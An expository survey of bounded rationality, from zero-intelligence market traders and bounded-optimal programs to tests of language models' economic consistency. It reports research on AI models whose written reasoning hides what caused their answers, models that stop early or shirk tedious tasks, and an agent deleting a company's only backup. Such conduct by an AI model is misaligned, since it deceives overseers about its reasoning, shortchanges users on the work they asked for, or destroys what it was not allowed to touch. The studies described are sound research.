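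Each of Cliff's traders adjusts its profit margin in response to other traders' bids, offers and deals. A seller with a cost of 50 and a margin of 40% asks for 70. If another seller's unit goes for 60, this seller might move three tenths of the way towards that price and ask for 67. The margin works much like the aspiration level in Simon's model, rising when sales are easy and falling when they are not. With this one addition, prices settled in markets where random traders' prices did not. Ladley notes that the addition also means researchers can no longer attribute the results to the auction alone.

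Random traders remain useful as a benchmark because any pattern they reproduce can be explained without strategy. In theory, a price ceiling above the equilibrium price has no effect, but in laboratory markets it does. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, found that random traders account for many of these effects, though not all. Ladley also reports that a model of random orders, which J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues fitted to London Stock Exchange data, explained 96% of the variation in the gap between the best bid and the best offer.

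### Two readings of the same experiment

Simon already doubted that real markets reach a Pareto optimum, and he took the experiment as support. If "stupid" traders, who know only the price at which they would start to lose money, can balance supply and demand, then the fact that real markets often clear is no evidence that anyone in them is optimising. He called market clearing the only property of markets with solid empirical support.

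This leaves out Gode and Sunder's main measure, the share of possible gains that a market realises. A market that realises 99% of them does much more than clear, because almost nothing remains that would make its traders better off. Simon's caution is easier to defend outside the laboratory, where nobody can observe people's values and costs to calculate the largest possible gain, and where trades may harm people who take no part in them.

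Sunder draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Psychologists had spent decades showing that people do not maximise, and many economists therefore doubted the theory of competitive equilibrium. If traders who do not try to maximise still reach nearly the allocation that the theory predicts, the psychologists' evidence gives much less reason to doubt the theory. Sunder considers it "as robust as its strongest proponents believe it to be". He adds that random traders also reach Pareto optimal results when they exchange two goods directly, and that some markets for uncertain assets reach the predicted equilibrium even when traders use biased rules of thumb.

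In *Markets as Artifacts* (2002), Sunder argued that economists can study markets without first settling how people think. He supported this with Simon's point that one can often predict how a system behaves while knowing little about its inner workings.

The results support Sunder more on allocation than on prices. Competitive equilibrium theory also predicts a price, and in the market with ten identical sellers random traders would miss it indefinitely. Efficiency in these experiments depends on rules about who may bid when, which the theory does not include. Sunder reports that efficiency also falls when several markets are linked and traders keep stocks between them. Together with the theorems of the 1970s, which show that rational consumers can produce a disorderly market, the experiments suggest that individual rationality and market rationality are separate.

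Vernon Smith generalised this in *Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics* (2003), based on his Nobel lecture. Constructivist rationality is deliberate reasoning about what to do or how to design an institution. Ecological rationality is the order that emerges in practices and institutions that people have developed by trial and error, often without understanding why they work. An economist who calculates an equilibrium price and recommends it is using constructivist rationality. The students in a double auction find nearly the same price without calculating it, under rules that traders developed long before economists had a theory of them.

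Smith wanted economists to use constructivist reasoning to understand such institutions and then test their proposals in the laboratory. His distinction also gives a name to what Gode and Sunder tried to isolate, the part of a market's performance that comes from its rules. But an institution's age does not show that its rules are good, because it may only have outlived worse ones, as Alchian said of firms. Experiments like Gode and Sunder's can test the rules directly by changing one at a time.

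### Bubbles

The double auction does much worse at pricing assets. In 1988 Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams published experiments in which people traded a share that paid a random dividend after each of 15 periods. In a typical version the dividend averaged 24 cents, so the share was worth 15 × 24 cents = $3.60 at the start and 24 cents less after each period. Everyone knew this, but in 14 of 22 experiments the price rose well above the value of the remaining dividends and then crashed. Bubbles were less common when the traders had been through the experiment before, but they still occurred.

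Allocative efficiency can't detect this failure. The dividends are the same whoever owns the share, so if traders care only about average earnings, the largest possible gain from trade is zero. Someone who pays $5 for a share worth $2 loses $3, and the seller gains $3. In an ordinary double auction, a buyer has a private value and no reason to bid above it. Here, a buyer who expects to resell at a higher price can have a reason to pay more than the share is worth, and so has to judge what other people will do.

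John Duffy and Utku Ünver (2006) reproduced the bubbles with what they called near-zero-intelligence traders. According to Ladley, they changed the random trader in three ways. It had a cash balance that it could not overdraw, instead of a private value. The price it quoted was partly random and partly tied to an anchor. Its chance of being a buyer started at 50% and fell during the experiment. Prices rose and then crashed, as they do with human traders. Gjerstad and Shachat would accept the cash balance as a budget constraint, but it did not keep prices near the share's value in this market. Because Duffy and Ünver estimated the model's settings from human data, the match shows that traders with very little strategy could produce a bubble, but it does not show that real traders think this way.

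Later evidence suggests that the traders' own abilities matter a great deal here. In *Cognitive Bubbles* (2018), Ciril Bosch-Rosa, Thomas Meissner and Antoni Bosch-Domènech gave people reasoning tests, then ran separate asset markets for low and high scorers. The usual bubbles and crashes occurred only in the low scorers' markets.

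## Defining rationality for machines with limited computation, 1995 to 2026

Gode and Sunder kept their trading program simple to find out what an auction could achieve without clever traders. Most programmers instead want the best results their computer can produce. Simon's advice to search until an option is good enough leaves them to decide how high to set the standard and which search method to use.

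In 1971 the British statistician I. J. Good distinguished "type I" rationality, which maximises expected utility in the ordinary way, from "type II", which also takes into account the time and effort that deliberation takes. In the 1980s the American computer scientist Eric Horvitz studied how programs should reason when time and memory are limited. He worked on flexible methods, which give a rough answer quickly and improve it for as long as they run, so a program can stop when further improvement is no longer worth the delay. But type II rationality leads to the regress problem, because working out how much to deliberate is also deliberation. Good proposed a fairly simple way for a chess program to decide how much to deliberate, though it was far from optimal.

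### The best program instead of the best choice

In 1995 the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, moved the optimising from the agent to its designer. They asked which program the designer should install, given the machine and the problems it will meet. A program is bounded-optimal if it performs best among all the programs that the machine can run in that environment. In symbols, it is

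argmax over *l* in *L*(*M*) of Σ *p*(*E*) × *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*)

Here *M* is the machine, *L*(*M*) is the set of programs it can run, *E* is an environment it might face, and *p*(*E*) is the probability of that environment. *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) is the value of everything that happens when *M* runs program *l* in *E*, including the effects of being slow. "Argmax" means the program that makes the sum largest.

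In chess, bounded optimality differs from always choosing the best move. A program that searched every line to the end of the game would find the best move, but Russell and Subramanian remark that it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and it would lose on the clock. A bounded-optimal program scores at least as many points overall under tournament rules as any other program the machine can run, even if it plays some bad moves. Such a program must exist because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs.

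Suppose method A produces an answer worth 100 after 10 seconds, and method B produces one worth 90 after 1 second. If each second reduces an answer's value by 2, A is worth 100 − 20 = 80 and B is worth 90 − 2 = 88, so the designer should install B. If the reduction is *c* per second, A is better when 100 − 10*c* is greater than 90 − *c*, or when *c* is below about 1.11.

Now suppose that each second used reduces the value of the result by 2 in half of the problems and by 0.5 in the other half. A is worth 95 when the reduction is 0.5, so an agent that always picked the right method would average (88 + 95)/2 = 91.5. Such an agent would meet the standard of type II rationality if we ignore the effort of picking. A program that always uses B averages 88.75. If the machine can tell which kind of problem it has in one second, a program that checks first averages 90.25, which is better than always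 using B. If checking takes three seconds, that program averages only 87.75, and the designer should install B alone so that the machine does not have to decide how long to think.

### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that sorts letters into bins by reading their postcodes. Letters arrive at irregular intervals, and the machine jams if it hasn't dealt with one before the next arrives. When a signal indicates that the next letter is coming, the machine sorts the current one using its best reading so far or rejects it.

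Suppose the machine has a fast reader that takes 2 seconds and is right 60% of the time, and a slow one that takes 5 seconds and is right 90% of the time. The table shows the share of letters that reach the correct bin.

| Program | Next letter equally likely at any time within 10 seconds | Next letter always after 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fast reader only | 48% | 60% |
| Slow reader only | 45% | 90% |
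| Fast reader, then slow reader | 57% | 60% |

Which program is best depends on how the mail arrives. When it arrives at irregular times, it helps to get a rough answer first and then try to improve it. When it arrives at regular times, a program that does this performs poorly, because the slow reader starts two seconds late and never finishes.

Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine with 40 possible readers. The slower readers were more accurate. When letters arrived about every ten seconds, the best sequence of readers scored about 7% higher than the best single reader on a measure combining accuracy, rejected letters and speed, without using extra computing power. The sequence also handled increasingly irregular arrivals better.

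They expected strict bounded optimality would be hard to reach for more complicated programs, so they defined a looser standard. Roughly, a program meets it if it would do at least as well on a machine faster by some fixed factor as any other program does on the original machine. A designer who doesn't know the deadline can meet this standard by having the program run the best method for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. Whatever the real deadline, the program finishes a method designed for at least that long in less than four times the deadline, so on a machine four times as fast it finishes in time.

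When delay makes an answer less valuable but the program receives no signal to stop, the designer gives it an aspiration level, and it stops when an answer meets that level. This is satisficing, except that the designer has calculated the standard. Russell and Subramanian thought Simon's work was useful for describing real decision-makers but said it had produced no general method for prescribing a design.

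### People as limited machines

Psychologists have applied the same definition to the human mind. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) sets out a procedure for doing so. A researcher specifies the problem a mental ability solves, assumes a set of basic mental operations and the time and effort each takes, and derives the method that makes the best use of them. As with methods A and B, the best method is the one with the highest expected value of the result minus the expected value of the time and mental effort it uses. The researcher then compares this method with what people do and revises the assumptions if the two differ.

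Limited computation may explain why people match frequencies, guessing X about 70% of the time when they see it 70% of the time. In 2014, Edward Vul and colleagues explained this by supposing that people imagine possible outcomes before they guess. Someone who imagines one outcome and guesses it is right 58% of the time, while someone who imagines three and guesses the majority is right 61% of the time. If imagining an outcome takes one second and making the guess takes three, the first person gets 14.5 guesses right every 100 seconds and the second about 10. Imagining more outcomes is more worthwhile when more is at stake in each guess, and experiments have found that people move away from matching as the rewards rise.

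However, the analysis considers only methods that imagine new outcomes for each guess. Someone who has noticed that X is more common can say X every time, which is faster and more accurate. Whether matching is the best method therefore depends on which methods the researcher assumes people have.

Another study comes closer to a real prediction. People chose between several bets whose payoffs stayed hidden until they clicked on them. A computer searched for the best strategy, given a penalty for each click, and for some problems it found a rule that researchers had not described before. A person using the rule checks only each bet's payoff for the most likely outcome and takes the first bet whose payoff is high enough. This is a form of satisficing, which Simon had assumed but which here resulted from the calculation. In a later experiment, people used the rule in the kind of problem for which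 the computer had found it best.

In related work on planning, people balanced decision quality against time about 86% as well as possible, though their steps matched the best strategy only about 55% of the time. Evidently, people can depart from the best strategy often without losing much.

Lieder and Griffiths agree with Simon that sensible people use simple rules and that the limits of the mind help determine which rules are sensible. Unlike Simon, they look for the best of those rules. They don't think people calculate the best rule, and on this point they distinguish their view from Stigler's theory of search. On their account, evolution, learning and growing up have already largely shaped these rules, and a person just applies them. They expect the resulting rules to be imperfect, and they use optimality to generate hypotheses, not to claim that people are rational.

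### Rules that suit their surroundings

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues study which simple rules work in which environments, without requiring any rule to be the best possible. Their approach, which they call ecological rationality, develops the idea in Simon's 1956 paper that an organism with a very simple rule can live well in the right surroundings.

Their best-known rule, take-the-best, is for deciding which of two things is greater, such as which of two cities has more people. The user considers one clue at a time, beginning with the most reliable, and never weighs one clue against another. If one city is the national capital and the other is not, the user picks the capital and stops. If neither is, the user goes on to the next clue, perhaps whether the city has a team in the top football league.

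In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested the rule on 20 data sets, on subjects ranging from house prices to the fertility of fish. They compared it with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives every clue a weight, and with tallying, which counts the clues on each side. They trained each method on half of the data and tested its predictions on the other half.

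| Method | Average number of clues used | Correct on the data it learned from | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the old data best but predicted the new data worst. With few examples, it gives weight to some patterns that are due to chance. Take-the-best ignores most of the data, so it picks up fewer chance patterns. This defence of simple rules differs from Horvitz's and from Russell and Subramanian's, because the simple rule would be more accurate here even with unlimited computation.

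The margins are small, though, and ordinary regression is not the hardest method to beat. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed in 2018 that take-the-best and tallying are extreme cases of a statistical method that starts with strong assumptions and adjusts them to fit the data. In their simulations, versions between those extremes and ordinary regression did better than either. Giving weak clues less weight worked better than ignoring them, at least when the extra calculation was not counted against it.

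One decision is not enough to judge such a rule, because a bad rule may succeed by chance. Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, therefore argues for judging it across an environment of similar problems. A puzzle in which take-the-best fails shows that people are foolish to use it only if such puzzles are common where they use it. This school stays closest to Simon, but it has less to offer a designer who wants to know whether a better rule exists, because comparing three methods shows only which of those three is best.

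### Who does the calculation, and who sets the costs?

Bounded optimality needs a probability for every environment the machine might face, and Simon doubted that anyone has such knowledge. The loss from a mistake can be small or very large. If the designer installs method B expecting each second to reduce the program's score by 2, and it reduces it by 0.5, the program scores 5.5 less than it would have with A. If the designer installs A expecting a reduction of 0.5 a second, and it is 10, the program scores zero when it could have scored 80.

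One reply is that the designer can learn from examples. Russell and Subramanian proved that a designer who estimates how good each method is from enough examples will, with high probability, end up with a program close to the best. The proof assumes that future problems resemble the examples, which they admitted is too restrictive because a program that learns may change the problems it later meets. Lieder and Griffiths respond by defining the best rule relative to what experience and evolution have revealed about the environment. This is more realistic, but it makes "best" depend on what the agent happened to meet.

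The definition also requires the designer to search for the best program, which may be harder than any problem the machine will face. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which can hold any of 2 to the power 67 million programs, a number with about 20 million digits. They did not claim to know which of these programs plays chess best.

Moving the calculation does help when the program will run many times. If working out that B beats A uses 1,000 units, and B gains 8 units on each problem, B recovers the 1,000 after 125 problems. A developer can also leave the search to training, which adjusts a program step by step towards better results. But training may stop at a local peak, like Simon's walker on Nob Hill. The resulting program did better than the others tried, but usually nobody knows how far it is from the best one the machine could run.

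A more damaging objection is that researchers can make any behaviour look optimal if they choose the penalties after observing it. If someone uses method B when the penalty for time is 0.5 a second, a researcher can justify that choice by adding 1 a second for boredom. Critics of resource-rational analysis pointed to human memory failures that are hard to explain by limited brain capacity. Lieder and Griffiths replied that memory may have adapted to navigation and social life rather than to ten-digit numbers. This is plausible, but without independent evidence about those earlier environments, one could explain almost any failure in a similar way.

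They agree that researchers should measure the limits, and researchers who fix the costs in advance can use the method to show where people fall short. In experiments, people judging which way a cloud of dots is moving wait for more evidence than would maximize their reward. The objection is weaker for machines because an engineer can measure a program's running time and electricity cost, though someone must still judge how much a second of delay matters to the user.

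Some philosophers object to changing the standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes their view that an ideal reasoner sets the standard and real people should come as close to it as they can. A set of 140 separate beliefs has about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations, so nobody can check them all for contradictions, but someone who checks more may still be reasoning better. This advice goes wrong in the A and B example because method A comes closer to the perfect answer, yet an agent that used it when time was scarce would do worse.

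### Optimal programs in a badly designed system

Russell and Subramanian define bounded optimality with other agents as part of the environment. They count Neyman's cooperating machines as an example of it, because each player picks the best machine within a limit. But mutual defection was also stable among those machines, so individually optimal programs don't guarantee a good joint result.

Agents can also harm one another by how they use computing power. Suppose ten agents share a computer. Each can run a light program worth 90 or a heavy one worth 100, but every heavy program slows the computer and lowers each agent's payoff by 2. An agent that switches to the heavy program gains 10 and loses 2, whatever the others do. Each agent therefore does best by running the heavy program, but when all ten do so, each gets 100 − 20 = 80 instead of the 90 it would get if they all ran the light one.

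A designer who chose all ten programs together would install the light program in every agent. If ten different companies own the agents, somebody has to change the rules. The owner of the computer could charge 18 for each heavy program, which is the harm it does to the other nine agents. An agent would then take a net loss of 10 by running the heavy program, so every agent would choose the light one.

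In *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) make the design of such rules central to their account of economies of artificial agents. They describe AI researchers as trying to build a synthetic version of the economists' perfectly rational agent, which they call *machina economicus*. If the researchers come close, economists' theories about designing rules may fit these agents better than they fit people, since the theories assume that participants reason well about their own interests.

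Good rules can also reduce the reasoning each agent has to do. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, an agent that values an item at 100 should bid less than 100, and the right amount depends on what it expects the others to bid. If the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, the agent can bid 100. Bidding less would never reduce the price it pays and might lose the auction. Bidding more would win extra auctions only when the price is above 100. The agent needs no model of its rivals, and the item goes to whoever values it most.

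Limits on computation also affect the designer of the rules. When agents bid for combinations of items, such as a landing slot together with a take-off slot, finding the most valuable way to allocate them is NP-hard. The auctioneer may therefore have to satisfice, accepting an allocation that is good enough. Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen showed in 2000 that if the auctioneer does this while keeping the usual payment rule, honest bidding is generally no longer the best strategy. This can bring back the strategic guessing that the rules were meant to remove. Even agents as rational as Parkes and Wellman's would therefore not be enough for an efficient economy, which also depends on what the institution can compute.

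### Judging an AI agent by what it had to work with

Today's AI agents make up much of their plan while they work, so a programmer can't inspect that plan beforehand. Drawing on Simon, Foster (2026) suggests in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that an agent's behaviour should count as correct if its decisions were reasonable given its information and abilities. Computer scientists usually call a program correct if it gives the right output for each input, whatever resources it used. Under Foster's definition, an agent can behave correctly and still fail at its task. This is close to Simon's procedural rationality.

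Suppose an agent has five minutes to book a flight for under $450. It books one for $420, and its owner later discovers that another airline, whose website was down during the search, had a seat for $380. Foster lists several standards for judging the agent. Its regret is $40 when compared with an agent that had full information, where regret is the gap between the agent's result and the best possible one. It succeeded by a satisficing standard of $450. Its success by the resource-relative standard depends on how it searched, and the same booking would count against it if it had taken the first flight it saw with four minutes left.

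It is hard to decide what counts as information the agent had. An agent could excuse any mistake by not looking if only the facts it has already read count, but the standard becomes impossible to meet if everything it could have looked up counts. A sensible middle course is to ask whether looking further was worth the time, which requires an estimate of the benefits and the resources used, like the one Good wanted. Foster treats such decisions as part of the agent's job, since it is always choosing how much computation, money, risk and human attention to spend on deciding.

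A reasonable decision can still be disastrous. For example, an agent might delete a company's only backup because every file it could see described that backup as a spare copy. Foster therefore adds limits that apply no matter how good the agent's reasons are, and recommends enforcing them with a small, trusted program outside the agent that blocks forbidden actions. Checking that program is far easier than checking every plan the agent might produce.

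Judging each decision by the information behind it also overlooks how decisions combine. Foster notes that a series of locally reasonable decisions can add up to a bad outcome. If an agent makes 20 decisions in a row, each with a 98% chance of being right, and one error spoils the result, the task fails about a third of the time, though an inspector might find nothing unreasonable in any single step. The same can happen when 20 agents make one decision each. Each agent could pass the resource-relative test while the group fails too often to be useful, so the people who run it need a separate standard for the group's results.

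## Testing language models as individual decision-makers, 2023 to 2026

A language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Its developers don't write a utility function into it, so to test whether it chooses rationally, researchers have to infer its goals from its choices, as economists do with people.

Some economists study language models as decision-makers, because companies now let models negotiate, buy and invest for them. Others use the models as stand-ins for people, for example by asking a thousand simulated customers about a new price. Behaviour that suits one purpose can make a model unsuitable for the other. Suppose 30% of people turn down a bet with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. A model that always accepts the bet would be a good agent for a client who cares only about average winnings, but a pollster who relied on it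 would predict that nobody turns the bet down.

### A test that needs no knowledge of the goal

Suppose an agent buys fruit on two days. On Monday an apple costs 1 and a pear costs 2, and it buys 2 apples and 4 pears. On Tuesday an apple costs 2 and a pear costs 1, and it buys 4 apples and 2 pears. It spends 10 each day, but on either day it could have bought the other day's basket for 8. If the agent always prefers more fruit to less, no stable preference explains both choices. It could have bought the same fruit for 16 instead of 20 by swapping the two days' purchases.

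An agent that bought 4 apples and 3 pears on Monday, then 3 apples and 4 pears on Tuesday, would pass this revealed-preference test. Each basket would have cost 11 on the other day, more than the agent could afford, so its choices don't conflict. With more purchases, the test also checks for longer cycles of preference.

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) explains why economists trust the test. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases passes if and only if some well-behaved utility function makes every purchase the best the agent could afford. An agent that passes will therefore pass any other test of utility maximisation on the same purchases. But Andrews stresses that a perfectly consistent model could have a terrible goal.

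An efficiency index measures how badly an agent fails by shrinking the budgets used in the comparisons until the contradictions disappear. In the fruit example, the rejected basket cost 8 out of a budget of 10, so the contradiction disappears once the budgets fall below 80% of their original size, and the index is 0.8. Agents without contradictions score 1. An agent with a contradiction can also score 1 if one of the rejected baskets would have cost exactly the full budget.

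### GPT-3.5 with 100 points to spend

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this test to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then used in ChatGPT. In each run, the model divided 100 points between two goods 25 times, at different prices. The researchers did 100 runs for each of four pairs of goods and also tested 347 Americans. The table shows the average efficiency index.

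| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 listed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today or in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself or a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The model was more consistent than people in the original version. The test was hard to pass by chance, since 99.9% of simulated consumers who, like Becker's, chose at random failed it.

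The model's scores fell when the researchers wrote prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", although this left every budget unchanged. When dividing money between itself and a stranger, the model tended to buy more units for whichever of the two had the higher price. Its scores also fell when it picked from 11 listed combinations. People also became less consistent, but not by as much.

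An agent can score well on this test even if its choices don't depend on what it is buying. One that always spends half its points on each good never contradicts itself, so it is fully rational by the standard of consistency, but it would buy meat even for a vegetarian. Chen and colleagues estimated how much weight the model gave to one good over the other, where 0.5 means equal weight. The estimates were between 0.50 and 0.52 for all four pairs, so the model treated a stranger's money almost like its own and meat almost like tomatoes.

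### Six fields and six standards

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined questionnaires, puzzles and games from six fields, each with its own idea of what is rational.

| Field | What earns a high score | Stronger models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Describing oneself as reflective, in control of one's emotions and fond of hard thinking | Mixed |
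| Cognitive science | Correct reasoning, open-mindedness and few biases | Better on many tasks, worse at formal logic |
| Decision-making | A deliberate style and few biases | Better on most biases |
| Economics | Maximising utility and judging one's own accuracy well | More worried about risks |
| Game theory | Playing close to the equilibrium | Mostly worse |
| Collective rationality | High joint payoffs and accurate group answers | Mostly better |

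The results in the last two rows partly reflect how the benchmark scores each game. It counts defection as rational in a single prisoner's dilemma, but in an endlessly repeated one it rewards high joint payoffs, which the players get by cooperating. Both standards are defensible because the games differ, but a model that tends to cooperate in both will lose marks in the first and gain them in the second.

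The questionnaires are weaker evidence, because they record how a model describes itself. Most models rated themselves as more rational than people rate themselves, and many also described themselves as avoidant, dependent and spontaneous decision-makers. The same questionnaires may have been in their training data. The strongest models tested in the benchmark, such as GPT-4o, are long out of date, so the benchmark is more useful as a guide to the standards than to what current models can do.

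### Whether a model's preferences fit together

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models' preferences are complete and transitive. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, but the largest models' choices did so in less than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

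The researchers concluded that models develop coherent values as they get larger. Those values can still be objectionable. GPT-4o's fitted utilities imply that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life.

Fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is fairly easy, however, and doesn't show that the preferences extend to slightly different cases. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of one outcome ranked from worst to best. They had models choose between every version and 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one against the same unrelated outcome, but on average only 59.5% of the models' seven-version sequences met this standard. Yet when the models saw two versions of an outcome side by side, they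 picked the better one about 97% of the time.

The test is strict because one small dip fails a whole sequence, but it is also lenient because a model that chose all seven versions every time would pass without responding to their differences. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80%, but the smallest share of sequences with a reliable upward trend, 58%, so its pass rate may overstate its coherence. Ajayi and colleagues dispute that coherence grows with model size, since the small GPT-5.4 Mini passed more often than the full GPT-5.4.

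In both studies the models chose between descriptions, and their choices had no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start on whichever task they picked. More capable models had fewer cycles when choosing which questions to answer. They also seemed to have fewer when choosing between jobs from different industries, but that trend was not statistically reliable after the researchers excluded models that often chose an option because of its position on the page.

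The position of an option strongly affects a model's choice when the model cannot reason before answering. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios by giving a single letter. When both portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one position. This bias did no harm, and the models reliably rejected portfolios with both a lower return and a higher risk. Their transitivity scores ranged from 0.86 to 1.

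The models did much worse when the researchers added a third, clearly inferior portfolio. Such an option should not affect the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other, but it did in every model, with scores ranging from 0.12 to 0.92. The shift in odds rarely reversed a clear preference, so it matters mainly when two portfolios are nearly equal in value.

All twelve models were risk-averse, but to very different degrees. By the fitted formula, if the choice were between an average return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and an average return of 12% with a standard deviation of 35%, the least cautious model would take the higher return and the most cautious the lower one. Both choices are consistent, so a client can't use a test of rationality to choose between the two models. Buchanan and Foster also showed that further training can give a model whatever attitude to risk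 the client wants.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found a similar mixture of order and indecision in models' moral choices. It gave five models 12 sets of moral dilemmas each, and 36 of the 60 resulting sets of choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles. Only eight of those did so decisively, with the model choosing the higher-ranked principle at least nine times in ten, and six of the eight came from GPT-5.2.

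According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the results of revealed-preference tests vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. A company that wants to know whether a model will choose consistently should therefore test it on the company's own decisions, worded in several ways.

### Preferences that do not affect the work

An agent that prefers an outcome should be willing to work for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models are. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and told them that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others.

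Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. They preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models doing the work did worse when the money would go to a harmful cause, so they had not simply ignored the sponsor. When the prompt included a direct statement of how important it was to do well, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time.

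A fitted utility function summarises how a model answers one kind of question. In these experiments, it did not predict how well the model would work, which is what an employer needs to know. This weakens the case for treating the function as the model's goal.

### More reasoning and more consistent choices

Many models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can often set how much of this reasoning a model does. Researchers can therefore vary how much a decision-maker computes while keeping its knowledge and the problem the same, which Simon could not do with people. The table shows the share of sequences that passed the ladder test.

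| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 72% | 74% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 80% | 71% |

The smallest GPT-5.4 model with reasoning did better than the largest one without it. But reasoning lowered GLM's score, and part of the GPT models' gain may not reflect greater coherence. With reasoning on, fewer of the GPT models' sequences showed a reliable upward trend, which would be expected if the models had started making the same choice in every version.

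Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models' choices met the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions for expected utility in *Sparks of Rationality*. Models that reasoned before answering met the conditions more often, and they tended to maximise the average payoff when the prompt set no goal. Such a model would choose a 10% chance of $100 over a certain $5.

None of these scores accounts for the extra time and money that reasoning takes. Finding the bounded-optimal setting would require weighing these against more consistent choices.

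### Stated reasons and actual causes

Simon wanted to judge the procedure behind a decision, but a model's written reasoning may not be an accurate record of that procedure, because a model can reach its answer for one reason and write down another. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

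Tak and colleagues made a model's choices more cautious by adding a pattern associated with fear to its internal activity. Its written reasoning also took on a fearful tone and argued for avoiding risk. In the researchers' example, the reasoning is a panicky outburst about a dark sky and never mentions the intervention that caused the change.

So written reasoning can improve a choice without fully explaining it. To judge a model's procedure, an inspector has to change one thing at a time, such as the order of the options, and see whether the choice changes.

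### Satisficing or stopping early

An agent that hands in its first draft of a market report may be satisficing, or it may merely have stopped early. One could tell the difference by giving the agent some tasks where its first attempt is usually good and others where its first attempt is usually poor. A satisficer would try again more often on the tasks where its first attempt is usually poor, while an agent that just stops early would make about the same number of attempts on both.

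If the draft falls short of the company's standard, the agent has stopped too early by that standard. It may still have been satisficing by a lower standard of its own, or it may have applied the company's standard but overrated its first draft.

The competition experiment suggests that models often stop before doing their best. A sentence urging effort improved their work without giving them new information about the task. In Simon's terms, the sentence may have raised their aspiration level, but it may also have just led them to write more, since reports on technical failures grew by about 66 words.

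Models also avoid some kinds of work more than others. Wang and colleagues let them choose between a task and a version twice as long. For the same amount of text, models picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. Saving computation therefore can't explain this tendency, which was stronger in more capable models.

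### Models as stand-ins for people

Economists who want to use a language model in place of people need it to reproduce human inconsistencies and variety. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 coins, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, but people often reject low ones, and most proposers offer close to half.

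In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025), Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino first had three models play the ultimatum game without further instructions. As responders, the models accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins. The researchers then gave each of 1,000 simulated players the measured traits of a real American, including attitudes to risk, trust and inequality. They measured how much the simulated results differed from those of human players.

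| Model | Reduction in distance, proposers | Reduction in distance, responders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 24% |

These figures are for all 21 traits, but Gemini came closer to the human results with only six. In the other two models, responders improved more than proposers, probably because the traits include a dislike of having less than others and a willingness to punish, which are nearly instructions to reject low offers. A proposer has to predict what someone else will accept, and a list of the proposer's own traits helps less with that.

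The traits and the game results came from different groups of people, so the experiment shows that a simulated crowd can resemble a real one, but not that a simulated person resembles a particular individual. The simulation also imitates people's preferences more than the limits of their reasoning, because someone can reject an insulting offer without miscalculating.

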